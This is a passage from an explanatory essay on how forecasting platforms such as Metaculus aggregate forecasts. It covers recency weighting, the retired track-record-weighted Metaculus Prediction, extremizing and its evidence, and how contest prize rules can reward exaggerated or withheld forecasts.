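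Recency weighting has a cost, because it throws away some of the benefit of averaging. A standard measure of that cost is the effective number of forecasters,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w(n)\right)^2}{\sum_n w(n)^2}$$

which equals $N$ when everyone has the same weight. For 100 forecasters with Metaculus' weights it is about 34. If each person misses by 20 points in a random direction, a plain average of 100 forecasts misses by 2 points, and an average with these weights misses by 3.4. The weighting is worthwhile if the older forecasts have missed important news, and wasteful if nothing has changed since people made them.

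The formula also doesn't account for how much time has passed. On a quiet question, the newest forecast might be two years old. Automatic withdrawal, which Metaculus revised in June 2025, deals with some of these cases.

The Metaculus Prediction, which the company introduced in June 2017, did take accuracy into account, using an internal "reputation" that started at −0.5 for each new user. Whenever a question resolved, the system compared each participant's points with the others', rescaled the result to an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and averaged it into their reputation. A proprietary model then weighted and calibrated the forecasts and extremized the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. People who joined a question late usually earned fewer points, so their reputation could fall even if their forecast was good.

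Once the Community Prediction became visible on a question, Metaculus hid the Metaculus Prediction until the question closed, so readers could not consult it when it would have been most useful. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) compares exchange rate forecasts and treats the Metaculus Prediction as the crowd's, but people following those questions at the time would normally have seen only the Community Prediction.

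### The best against the rest

A Metaculus employee used the reputation scores to test whether a few of the best forecasters could replace the crowd. The test covered 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the employee ranked the participants by their reputation before the question began, then recalculated the Community Prediction from only the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 people, from everyone else, and from everyone except the worst 5 to 30. The employee then compared the Brier scores of these aggregates.

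The best forecasters never clearly beat the whole crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. The best five also did worse than all the other participants combined. Groups of the best 20 or more beat the remaining participants on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but did worse than them on questions with 200 or more.

Still, removing accurate forecasters always made the Community Prediction worse, and the more of them the employee removed, the worse it became. Groups of the best forecasters also did much better than random groups of the same size. The reputation score therefore reflected skill, but the best forecasters' skill did not make up for the smaller size of their group.

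Removing the worst forecasters made the Community Prediction slightly less accurate, which the employee had not expected. One possible reason is that new users started with a reputation of −0.5, below every established user with an average record. Removing the lowest reputations may therefore have mostly removed newcomers, whose forecasts may have been good. A few bad forecasts also do little damage to a median, because a forecast of 1% affects a median of 50% no more than a forecast of 30% does.

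These results apply to the people the reputation score picked out and to the recency-weighted median. Some of the best forecasters may have left old forecasts standing while the crowd kept updating, in which case the test would have understated their skill. Large crowds were also much rarer, with at least 100 forecasters on 507 questions, at least 200 on 175 and at least 600 on only 27. Nobody was paying these people or asking them to work together, so the test provides little evidence about a Pro Forecaster team whose members have agreed to keep working on a question.

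The Metaculus Prediction beat the other methods, including the full Community Prediction, in most comparisons. It included every forecaster but gave more weight to the better ones, which may be a better compromise than dropping people. But it also extremized and used something other than a median, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

Another comparison suggests that the weights were not essential. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* found that an extremizing formula that uses no track records performed about as well as the Metaculus Prediction on 899 resolved yes/no Metaculus questions.

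### How much the Metaculus Prediction gained

One much larger estimate, covering 2015 to 2021, put the Metaculus Prediction's advantage over the community median at 24% on yes/no questions and 9% on questions about numbers and dates. A critic who recalculated the figures could not reproduce the 24%.

The person who had made the estimate explained that the discrepancy arose because the figures came from Metaculus's "postdiction", which calibrated each result with data from all other questions, including those that resolved later. On 885 yes/no questions, the postdiction had an average log score of 0.519, 24% higher than the community's 0.419. But the postdiction relied partly on results that nobody could have known when the forecasts were live. A fair test has to use only questions that had already resolved when each forecast was made, as the Bayesian networks paper does with its accuracy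 weights.

Without this advantage, the gap almost disappears. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. "At resolution" means the final forecast, and "all times" averages over the time the question was open. The fifth row comes from *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* and the last from the Metaculus FAQ.

| Questions | Community | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's recount, all years, at resolution | 0.121 | **0.116** |
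| Critic's recount, all years, all times | 0.153 | **0.146** |
| Critic's recount, from July 2018, at resolution | **0.107** | 0.108 |
| Critic's recount, from July 2018, all times | **0.147** | 0.156 |
| All questions, all times | 0.127 | **0.122** |
| Resolved in 2021 | 0.108 | **0.107** |

The critic started the second count in July 2018 because the algorithm had existed only since June 2017 and might have looked more accurate on earlier questions because it had learned from them. On the later questions, the community median was more accurate on every measure the critic tried. But on questions about numbers and dates, the Metaculus Prediction stayed ahead by 3% to 5%.

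A difference of 0.001 is weak evidence about which method is better. If two aggregates typically differ by 5 percentage points on questions whose true chance is around 50%, one will score about 0.05 better than the other on any single question, and which one does will depend mostly on the outcome. Separating a true lead of 0.001 from luck would take about (2 × 0.05 / 0.001)², or 10,000, questions. The consistent difference of 0.005 over all questions is better evidence. If it is real, it is a useful gain, equivalent to reducing an aggregate's typical error from 10 percentage points to about 7. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* also reports that the difference was larger in some categories, including artificial intelligence.

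### Why Metaculus dropped it

Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, according to its FAQ, which gives no reason. The timing suggests that the feature was dropped when Metaculus rewrote its whole website that year, partly to make the code open source. Writing for the company in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, Chevalier explains that the old code dated from the site's launch in 2016 and that the new version had "some less-used features cut or simplified". Few users can have relied on the Metaculus Prediction, since they saw it only after a question closed.

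Chevalier also lists a planned replacement for the Metaculus Prediction, a new aggregation method that would be "simple, legible, accurate, and robust to manipulation and noise". The Metaculus Prediction was neither simple nor legible, and its advantage in accuracy was small at best. It also concentrated influence in a limited number of accounts, which could make the forecast easier to manipulate. But Metaculus does not seem to have abandoned weighting by track record. The same post mentions "giving more weight to better forecasters" as one of the benefits its aggregation algorithms could bring to new kinds of questions.

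When Metaculus (2025) reviewed its changes since mid-2024, it described the rewrite and the new option to withdraw a forecast, but not the end of the Metaculus Prediction. In *Updates to Metaculus API*, published before the new site launched, christian told people who download Metaculus data that the two aggregates would move to a new part of the database and that the Community Prediction would be called "recency_weighted".

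Now that the Metaculus Prediction is gone, Metaculus uses track records mainly to choose forecasters. For example, eight Pro Forecasters provided regular forecasts and analysis to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. In prediction markets, a trader's influence on the price depends on how much money they are willing to stake, not on a weighting formula.

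Some evidence suggests that small professional teams beat the larger crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a Metaculus ranking of AI models that includes the Pros and the Community Prediction for comparison. The Pros were ahead of the AI models, which were close to the Community Prediction, so the Pros were probably ahead of the Community Prediction too. This differs from the result of the employee's test, but the Pros were selected more strictly and were paid. Metaculus would have to give the same questions to equally good unpaid forecasters to find out how much of the Pros' lead comes from skill rather than extra work.

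## Pushing the aggregate towards 0 or 1

The Metaculus Prediction weighted people by track record and also extremized, meaning it moved the combined probability further towards 0% or 100%. The algorithm with which the Good Judgment Project won its tournament also extremized. A published forecast can reasonably be more confident than the people behind it, because a crowd often has more evidence than any one member and averaging doesn't account for this.

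### Why an average can be too timid

Two people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company will release a product this year. One talks to an engineer, the other studies a supplier's accounts, and both arrive at 70%, so their average is also 70%. Each has found evidence that moves the odds from even to 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the even odds by 7/3 twice, giving 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both people had read the same article instead, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 70% would be right.

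*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example with coins. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance that it is two-headed. If they watched the same flip, the combined forecast should be 2/3, and if they watched different flips, it should be 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those forecasts can be right in both.

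An average can be underconfident even if every forecaster is calibrated. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two people each get an independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Each says 70% or 30%, and each is calibrated. When both say 70%, their average is 70%, but the event happens 84% of the time. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident if the forecasts differ. Medians tend to be underconfident too.

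In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues attribute the problem partly to this missing information and partly to random error. They point out that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end pull the average towards 50%. If the best estimate is 95%, one forecaster may say 99% and another 81%, but nobody can overshoot by 14 points. The average of 81%, 95% and 99% is 92%, but the median is still 95%, so random error is a weak reason for extremizing a median such as the Community Prediction. Missing information is a reason for extremizing both averages and medians.

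### The formula and the geometric mean of odds

The usual method multiplies the average log odds by a factor $a$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90% in the last section had average log odds of 1.15, or 76%. Multiplying by $a = 1.5$ gives log odds of 1.73, which raises the aggregate to about 85%. A factor of 1 leaves the aggregate unchanged, and a factor below 1 pulls it towards 50%. Combining the forecasts of the two people with independent evidence about the product required a factor of 2. In Tetlock's illustration of the Good Judgment Project's method, which Sempere and Lawsen (2021) quote in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, 70% becomes 85% and 30% becomes 15%, which also takes a factor of about 2.

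With $a = 1$, the formula gives the geometric mean of the odds. The odds for 60%, 70% and 90% are 1.5, 2.33 and 9. Their product is 31.5, and its cube root is 3.16, which is again 76%. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too, so the result is the same whether forecasters update before or after their forecasts are combined. The plain average of probabilities lacks this property.

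Which average is better also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one expert says 10% and another 50%, and nobody knows which to trust. Picking one at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The plain average, 30%, improves both scores by 0.04, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. Under the log score, the largest guaranteed improvement comes from forecasting 25%, the probability given by the geometric mean of the odds.

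The geometric mean gives a lot of influence to forecasts near zero. Forecasts of 10% and 0.1% combine to 1%, while their plain average is about 5%. The plain average is right if the forecasts come from two equally likely models, exactly one of which is correct. The case for the geometric mean is stronger if they come from two people who have each weighed all the evidence they could find.

Extremizing also needs a starting point. The formula moves forecasts away from 50%, but Satopää and Ungar point out that the aggregate should move away from the base rate, the probability that someone without any special information would give. In their example it rains on 20% of days, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the aggregate should rise. If $b$ is the log odds of the base rate and $m$ the average log odds of the forecasts,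 the corrected formula is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + a\,(m - b)$$

With $a = 1.5$ this gives 36%, whereas the simpler formula gives 22%, nearly back at the base rate.

### How much to extremize

A platform can estimate the factor from resolved questions, for example with the simple logit model that Satopää, Baron and others published in 2014. *Extremizing with the logistic model* derives a similar formula. If each forecaster has a fraction $\lambda$ of the available information, their log odds will on average be $\lambda$ times the log odds that all the information would justify. Dividing the average log odds by $\lambda$ corrects for this, so the factor is $1/\lambda$, or 2 if each forecaster has half of the information.

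On geopolitical questions, the best-fitting factors ranged from 1.16 to 3.92, according to Jaime Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. That range is too wide to give much guidance, since an aggregate of 76% would become 79% at one end and 99% at the other. Sevilla also warns that a factor chosen because it worked best on past questions may partly reflect luck on those questions.

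Satopää and colleagues instead derive the factor from what the forecasters know, using what they call the partial information framework. In their main model, all the information about an event is a pool of tiny clues, some for it and some against it, and the event happens if the clues for it outweigh the others. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and gives the probability that this part supports. If $N$ forecasters each see a share $\delta$ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction $\lambda$ of their clues in common, the factor is

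$$a = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}$$

This factor applies on the probit scale, which converts probabilities into distances along a bell curve and behaves much like log odds. The results below are for ten forecasters who each see a tenth of the pool and whose forecasts average 70%.

| Clues that any two forecasters have in common | Factor | 70% becomes |
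|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 70% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 72% |
| 80% | 1.23 | 74% |
| 50% | 1.91 | 84% |
| 20% | 4.23 | 99% |

Small differences in overlap matter a great deal when forecasters share little of their information, but not much when they share most of it. The model can estimate both $\delta$ and $\lambda$ from the forecasts alone, because well-informed people tend to give more extreme forecasts and people with the same information tend to agree. But those estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, since ten people may agree after reading the same report or after ten independent investigations.

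### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

A platform that can't estimate the overlap can choose a factor that limits the damage if it guesses wrong. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) imagine several experts estimating a quantity, such as next year's economic growth. An adversary distributes the evidence among them to make the chosen method of combining their estimates do as badly as possible. They then calculate what share of the possible improvement over the base rate the method is still guaranteed to achieve, where 100% is the improvement achieved by someone who had seen all the experts' evidence.

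| Experts | Trusting one at random | Averaging | Averaging and extremizing | Factor used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.41 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |

For $k$ experts the factor is

$$a = \frac{k\left(\sqrt{3k^2-3k+1}-2\right)}{k^2-k-1}$$

It reaches 1.62 for ten experts and approaches $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, for a very large crowd.

The factor stays small because extremizing too much is worse than extremizing too little. The best factor may be 10 for ten experts with independent evidence, but it is 1 if their evidence is identical. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example of these two cases, using a factor of 1 when the evidence is independent still captures 19% of the possible improvement, while using 10 when it is identical gives an estimate far worse than the base rate. If these were the only two possibilities, the best compromise would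 be 1.82.

The result assumes that the platform knows the base rate and that each additional piece of evidence is worth less the more evidence one already has. It also measures success by the squared error in the worst case, which may be unlike the typical case. The assumption about evidence fails if, for example, two experts each see a different coin and the event happens only if the coins differ. Both will say 50%, although together they know the answer, and extremizing cannot move a forecast of 50%.

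The theorem is about estimates of quantities, and Sevilla had to assume that it also applies to the log odds of probabilities. Neyman told Sevilla that platforms should ultimately choose the factor from data.

### Who is in the crowd

An average forecast needs less extremizing when the forecasters share information. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or none. They explain that superforecasters know a lot and work in groups, so each forecast already includes most of what the team knows. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the average forecast of people who rated themselves as more expert also seemed to need less extremizing.

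In their model, forecasts from better-informed people need more extremizing if the overlap in their information stays the same, because the group as a whole then knows much more. Experts' forecasts need less only if the experts mostly know the same things. A platform should therefore not use a small extremizing factor just because its forecasters are good. Forecasts from ten specialists who work separately in different fields may need more extremizing than those from ten generalists who read the same newspapers.

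Satopää and colleagues tested their formula on forecasts of 123 events by 44 superforecasters from the tournament's second year. Of these events, 23 happened. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.132, the geometric mean of odds 0.128 and the model's extremized aggregate 0.123. Someone who gave every event a 19% chance would have scored 0.152. Some extremizing seemed to improve the aggregate of these superforecasters' forecasts, but the evidence is weak. By the last section's arithmetic, it takes about 400 questions to distinguish a Brier score lead of 0.005 from luck if the two aggregates typically differ by 5 percentage points.

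The proof that averages are underconfident assumes calibrated forecasters, but a crowd can also be overconfident. If people say 90% when their evidence supports 70%, their average will be too extreme, and multiplying its log odds by about 0.4 would correct it. Researchers call this correction anti-extremizing, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when it is appropriate. In many real crowds, individual overconfidence and the underconfidence caused by averaging are both present and can cancel out.

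Extremizing can also move the aggregate further from the view of a minority that knows something the others do not. If nine people say 30% and one who has read the contract says 95%, the median is 30%, and extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 22%. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022), recent research shows that aggregates can improve if they take account of contrarian minorities. Extremizing also enlarges any bias the whole crowd shares, which is a danger for forecasts about AI.

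### Tests on Metaculus

In the first tests on Metaculus data, an extremized geometric mean of odds was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on about 850 resolved yes/no questions. In a second attempt, a smaller factor of 1.5 beat the alternatives on recent questions.

Sevilla then tested Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which did not come from Metaculus data, on 899 resolved questions. The table gives Brier scores with and without the recency weights that the Community Prediction uses.

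| Method | With recency weights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| The same, with the factor that fitted best in hindsight (about 1.5) | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | **0.106** | **0.120** |

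The factor from the theorem did as well as the factor that fitted best in hindsight, which is evidence that the gain did not come merely from trying many factors. But recency weights improved the geometric mean of odds by 0.014, about three times as much as extremizing did.

The last row starts from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved Yes, which nobody could have known exactly in advance. Sevilla argues that the share was fairly stable, but the running figure mostly ranged from 28% to 37%. Metaculus users have also tended to overestimate how often questions resolve Yes, and a lower starting point may help by correcting for this.

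One critic argued that these gains came mostly from the site's early years. By Metaculus' measure, the community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. Extremizing will look good on any set of questions that includes a long underconfident period, and unless the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, someone who picks the factor after seeing the results can always find one that helps. The critic therefore ran a fairer test, choosing the factor that worked best on the previous 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over roughly 200 questions, the extremized forecast beat the unextremized one by a margin too small to see on a chart.

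Metaculus may have become less underconfident because its forecasters improved by learning from their scores, or because the growing crowd became more accurate. The critic also suggested that extremizing makes less sense when people can see one another's forecasts. Forecasters who look at the Community Prediction first absorb some of what the others know. The forecasters' information then overlaps more, so the partial information framework implies a smaller extremizing factor. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to prediction markets, where every trader sees the price.

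Defenders of extremizing replied that a community's confidence changes slowly, so its last hundred questions should be a fair guide to the next hundred. That supports re-estimating the extremizing factor regularly, but not using a fixed one such as 1.73. If the recent estimate is close to 1, the platform can stop extremizing.

A factor that is too large is especially harmful to confident forecasts. With a factor of 1.73, a forecast of 95% becomes 99.4%. If the event happens, the log score improves by 0.05, and if it doesn't, the score falls by 2.1. Extremizing therefore raises the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 95% happen more than about 98% of the time. If the crowd is calibrated, extremizing will improve the score on about 19 out of 20 such questions and still lower the average. A short test can miss this because it may not include any of the questions where the event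 doesn't happen.

### A scoring rule that rewards extremizing

Some of the evidence for extremizing comes from a tournament with a flawed scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen studied the rule that Good Judgment Open and similar platforms use, which multiplies a forecaster's average Brier score by the fraction of the question's open period during which they had an active forecast. The rule is flawed because this period ends when the question resolves. If a question scheduled to last a year resolves after two weeks, someone who forecast for those two weeks gets full weight. If it stays open all year, the same two weeks get a weight of only 2/52.

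Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens within two weeks, and otherwise it will certainly not happen and the question will resolve No after a year. For the first two weeks the forecaster says $p$, and after that 0%. The expected score is

$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest at $p = 74\%$, so a forecaster who honestly says 10% will do worse than one who says 74%. If the early period is only one day of a two-year question, someone who believes 1% would do best to say about 88%.

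The same flaw can make extremizing look useful when it isn't. In another of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the question's scheduled life and no chance after that. A forecaster who says 60% during the first half has an expected score of 0.168. Extremizing to 75% improves it to 0.150, even though 60% is the correct probability and would have the best expected score under a proper scoring rule.

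But the flaw rewards higher probabilities on questions that can resolve early only as Yes, not extremizing in general. If the chance in the same example were 30%, the best answer would be 46%, which is closer to 50%. The flaw is therefore a reason to raise forecasts that are already above 50%, but not to push low ones towards zero.

Sempere and Lawsen think the flaw probably had a small effect on the Good Judgment Project's results. The project's superforecasters beat the other research teams by 35% to 72%, far more than the 10% to 20% they suggest the project might have gained from it. Good Judgment Inc, the project's successor company, told them it had known about the problem and raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but the other participants voted against fixing it.

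A platform can fix the rule by dividing by the question's scheduled life instead of its actual life. Metaculus already does this, which is one reason its questions are a better test of extremizing. Sevilla's comparison also used ordinary Brier scores, so the flaw cannot explain the gains on those 899 questions. A contest that pays only its top few places can also tempt individual forecasters to exaggerate.

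## Scores, prizes and pay

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best strategy only for forecasters who want the highest expected score. Paying people in proportion to their scores would give them that aim, but *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that such payments are rare outside laboratories. Most platforms run contests instead, because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. Whether honest forecasts still earn the most depends on how the contest turns scores into money.

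### How Metaculus divides a prize pool

Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each entrant's peer scores over a tournament, squared the total, and shared the prize pool in proportion to the squares. If $S_i$ is entrant $i$'s total, their share is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\max(S_i, 0)^2}{\sum_j \max(S_j, 0)^2}$$

so anyone with a negative total gets nothing. If three entrants finish with 300, 200 and 100 points and everyone else finishes below zero, the squares are 90,000, 40,000 and 10,000. The three earn 64%, 29% and 7% of the pool, which from $5,000 is $3,214, $1,429 and $357.

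Squaring rewards people for answering every question and starting early, because unanswered questions and the time before a first forecast both score zero. If the leader had answered only half the questions and finished with 150 points, their share would have been 31%.

The rule isn't quite proper. Suppose everyone, including the leader, thinks the last question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes. If the leader says 80%, they score zero and keep their $3,214. If they say 90%, they gain 12 points four times out of five and lose 69 otherwise, and their expected prize falls to about $3,157. But a fourth entrant with only 50 points would raise their expected prize from $88 to about $106 by saying 90%. They have little to lose, because a total below zero pays the same as zero.

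Metaculus acknowledges this for forecasters whose totals are near zero, but calls it an edge case that they can safely ignore. It also says the rule is effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters if a tournament has enough independent questions. The sums of money are small, but peer scores average zero by design, so totals near zero are common, and forecasters with those totals still contribute to the Community Prediction.

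The previous rule was worse. It added up relative scores, which compare a forecaster with the median of the others, and calculated

$$\text{Take} = e^{\text{Score}} \times \text{Coverage}$$

where coverage was the average share of each question's life for which the person had a forecast standing. Each person's prize was proportional to their take. The exponential gave nearly everything to the leader in a long tournament. With full coverage, scores of 10, 8 and 6 earned 87%, 12% and 2% of the pool, while squaring the same numbers gives 50%, 32% and 18%.

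It also encouraged exaggeration, because the exponential cancels the logarithm that makes the score proper. If the score uses natural logarithms, a forecast of $p$ on a question where the median is $m$ multiplies the forecaster's take by $p/m$ if the answer is Yes and by $(1-p)/(1-m)$ if it is No. Someone who believes the probability is 80% when the median is 70% can expect to multiply their take by 1.05 if they forecast 80% and by 1.14 if they forecast 99.9%. The advantage is smaller for someone who already has most of the pool, but everyone else could expect to win the most by forecasting near-certainty.

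### Prizes for the top few places

Many contests pay only the entrants who finish first, or in the top three or five. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't. If Alice says 0% or 100% instead, her chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

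A better-informed rival can also give a forecaster a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and the other thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) concluded in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1.

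Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much a skilled forecaster could gain by distorting their answers. In one contest, 30 ordinary forecasters and one perfect forecaster answered five questions about quantities, and the top three won prizes. When honest, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, slightly more than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Luck in the simulation probably inflates the last two figures a little, because they are the best results from many distortions tried.

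They also simulated ten yes/no questions with four kinds of forecaster. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and moved it at random to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Unskilled forecasters came next, then skilled forecasters who exaggerated every answer a little, and honest skilled forecasters came last. Moving one 50% forecast to certainty makes its Brier score 0.25 better half the time and 0.75 worse the other half. This worsens a forecaster's expected score, but it is worthwhile if only the top five win prizes.

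Andrew Landgraf did something similar to win a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. Entrants predicted the results of the American college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five places, which won prizes.

Forecasters have less reason to distort their answers in contests with more questions, because luck matters less and the best forecasters can win honestly. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the gain from distorting one answer was much smaller after about ten questions. But *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that even in a long contest, a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being too cautious.

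Suppose a contest has 12 questions, each with one answer that is 90% likely to be right. One entrant knows these answers and their probabilities, while their only rival says 50% every time. If the entrant honestly says 90%, they get the better total Brier score as long as no more than three of the likely answers turn out wrong. If they say 70% instead, they still win with four wrong, and their chance of losing falls from 2.6% to 0.4%. But their expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13, so the organiser gets less useful forecasts.

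Few real contests have such a gap between first and second. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be approximately honest if each has a chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts.

### What exaggeration does to the aggregate

A few exaggerated forecasts have little effect on a median, but they can move a mean. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that the site's graphs have shown the mean of the newest 40% of forecasts, instead of their median, since August 2022. If that mean covers 20 people and one moves from 60% to 100%, the mean rises by two percentage points.

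Competition may even improve a simple average of forecasts. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) models forecasters who each have some public and some private information and compete to be closest to the true value of a quantity. In this model, the average of their strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of their honest ones. The likely reason is that honest forecasts all include the same public information, so their average gives it too much weight, while competitors who want to stand out rely more on their private information.

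Extremizing honest forecasts is better than relying on forecasters to exaggerate. It can give a platform a similar benefit, and exaggeration also corrupts the track records that platforms use to choose and weight forecasters. In Sempere and Lawsen's ten-question simulation, a platform that hired the top five forecasters would have been more likely to pick a given unskilled forecaster than a given honest, skilled one.

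### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a rule has only as many possible results as there are entrants, while an entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do just as well as the true one. Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better scores giving better chances. For one question and $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

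$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\right)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 minus their Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises if they beat the average of the others and falls if they don't. The chances always add up to 1.

Applied to Alice, Bob and Charlie, the lottery gives the following results.

| | Chance of winning if the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
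|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (50%) | 38.7% | 38.7% | **38.7%** |
| Bob (90%) | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie (10%) | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

Alice now has the best chance of winning, and forecasting 100% would reduce it to 30.3%. Honesty is best because a forecaster's chance of winning is a proper score plus terms they can't influence.

When a single lottery decides the prize, the best forecaster usually loses, because nobody can have more than a $2/n$ chance of winning, which is 2% in a contest of 100 people. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster will almost certainly win.

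But choosing a winner by lotteries takes many questions. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number needed grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ entrants, compared with $\log n$ if everyone is honest and the top score wins. Suppose an organiser with 100 entrants wants to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. By their formulas, about 1,500 questions are enough if everyone is honest and the top score wins, and about 444,000 if the lotteries decide. Both are worst-case guarantees, and real contests would need fewer questions, but no forecasting platform could run a contest with even a tenth of the larger number.

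Frongillo and colleagues also propose a compromise under which contestants do best by reporting close to what they believe. It needs about as few questions as choosing the top scorer, but it still picks the winner partly at random, which is hard to get contestants to accept. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used either method.

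Srinivasan and colleagues propose keeping a fixed rule but removing some of the luck. If an event had a 5% chance and happened anyway, someone who said 6% gets a very poor Brier score. The new rule would instead compare that forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants, perhaps 4%. They tested this on the blog Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest, with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, and on data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In both, the new scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. Old data can't show whether people would report honestly under the new rule, and the proof that they would assumes that the contest could score them against the true probabilities.

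Metaculus' squared shares are a more practical compromise. A slightly higher or lower total score always means slightly more or less money, with no sudden drop in prize between third place and fourth.

Sempere and Lawsen point out that lotteries also don't stop forecasters from exaggerating if a high rank is worth more to them than the prize, and that forecasters can publicise the contests they did well in and keep quiet about the rest. One remedy they list is to keep the winners anonymous, though organisers might then have to offer more money.

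### Hiding information

Comparative scores can discourage forecasters from sharing information. Suppose nine people forecast 50% and a tenth finds evidence that justifies 90%. If the tenth forecasts 90% without sharing the evidence, their expected peer score is +37. If they post the evidence and the others move to 80%, their expected score is only +4. But the platform benefits more when they share the evidence, because the median rises from 50% to 80%, whereas a single forecast of 90% wouldn't move it.

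Sempere and Lawsen found signs of this on Metaculus. One of its top ten forecasters said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that sharing wasn't in their interest. Half of the top ten commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, although one commented on 60%. After the first round of Metaculus' $50,000 Forecasting AI Progress tournament drew few comments, the organisers required at least three from each participant. Participants can meet that requirement and still leave out whatever gives them an advantage.

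False information is a greater danger where money is at stake. In 2017 a little-known company, Delphi Analytica, published an apparently fake poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. On the prediction market PredictIt, contracts on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70 the same day. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen did not think false information was an urgent problem for forecasting contests, but suggested that it might become one if the contests grew.

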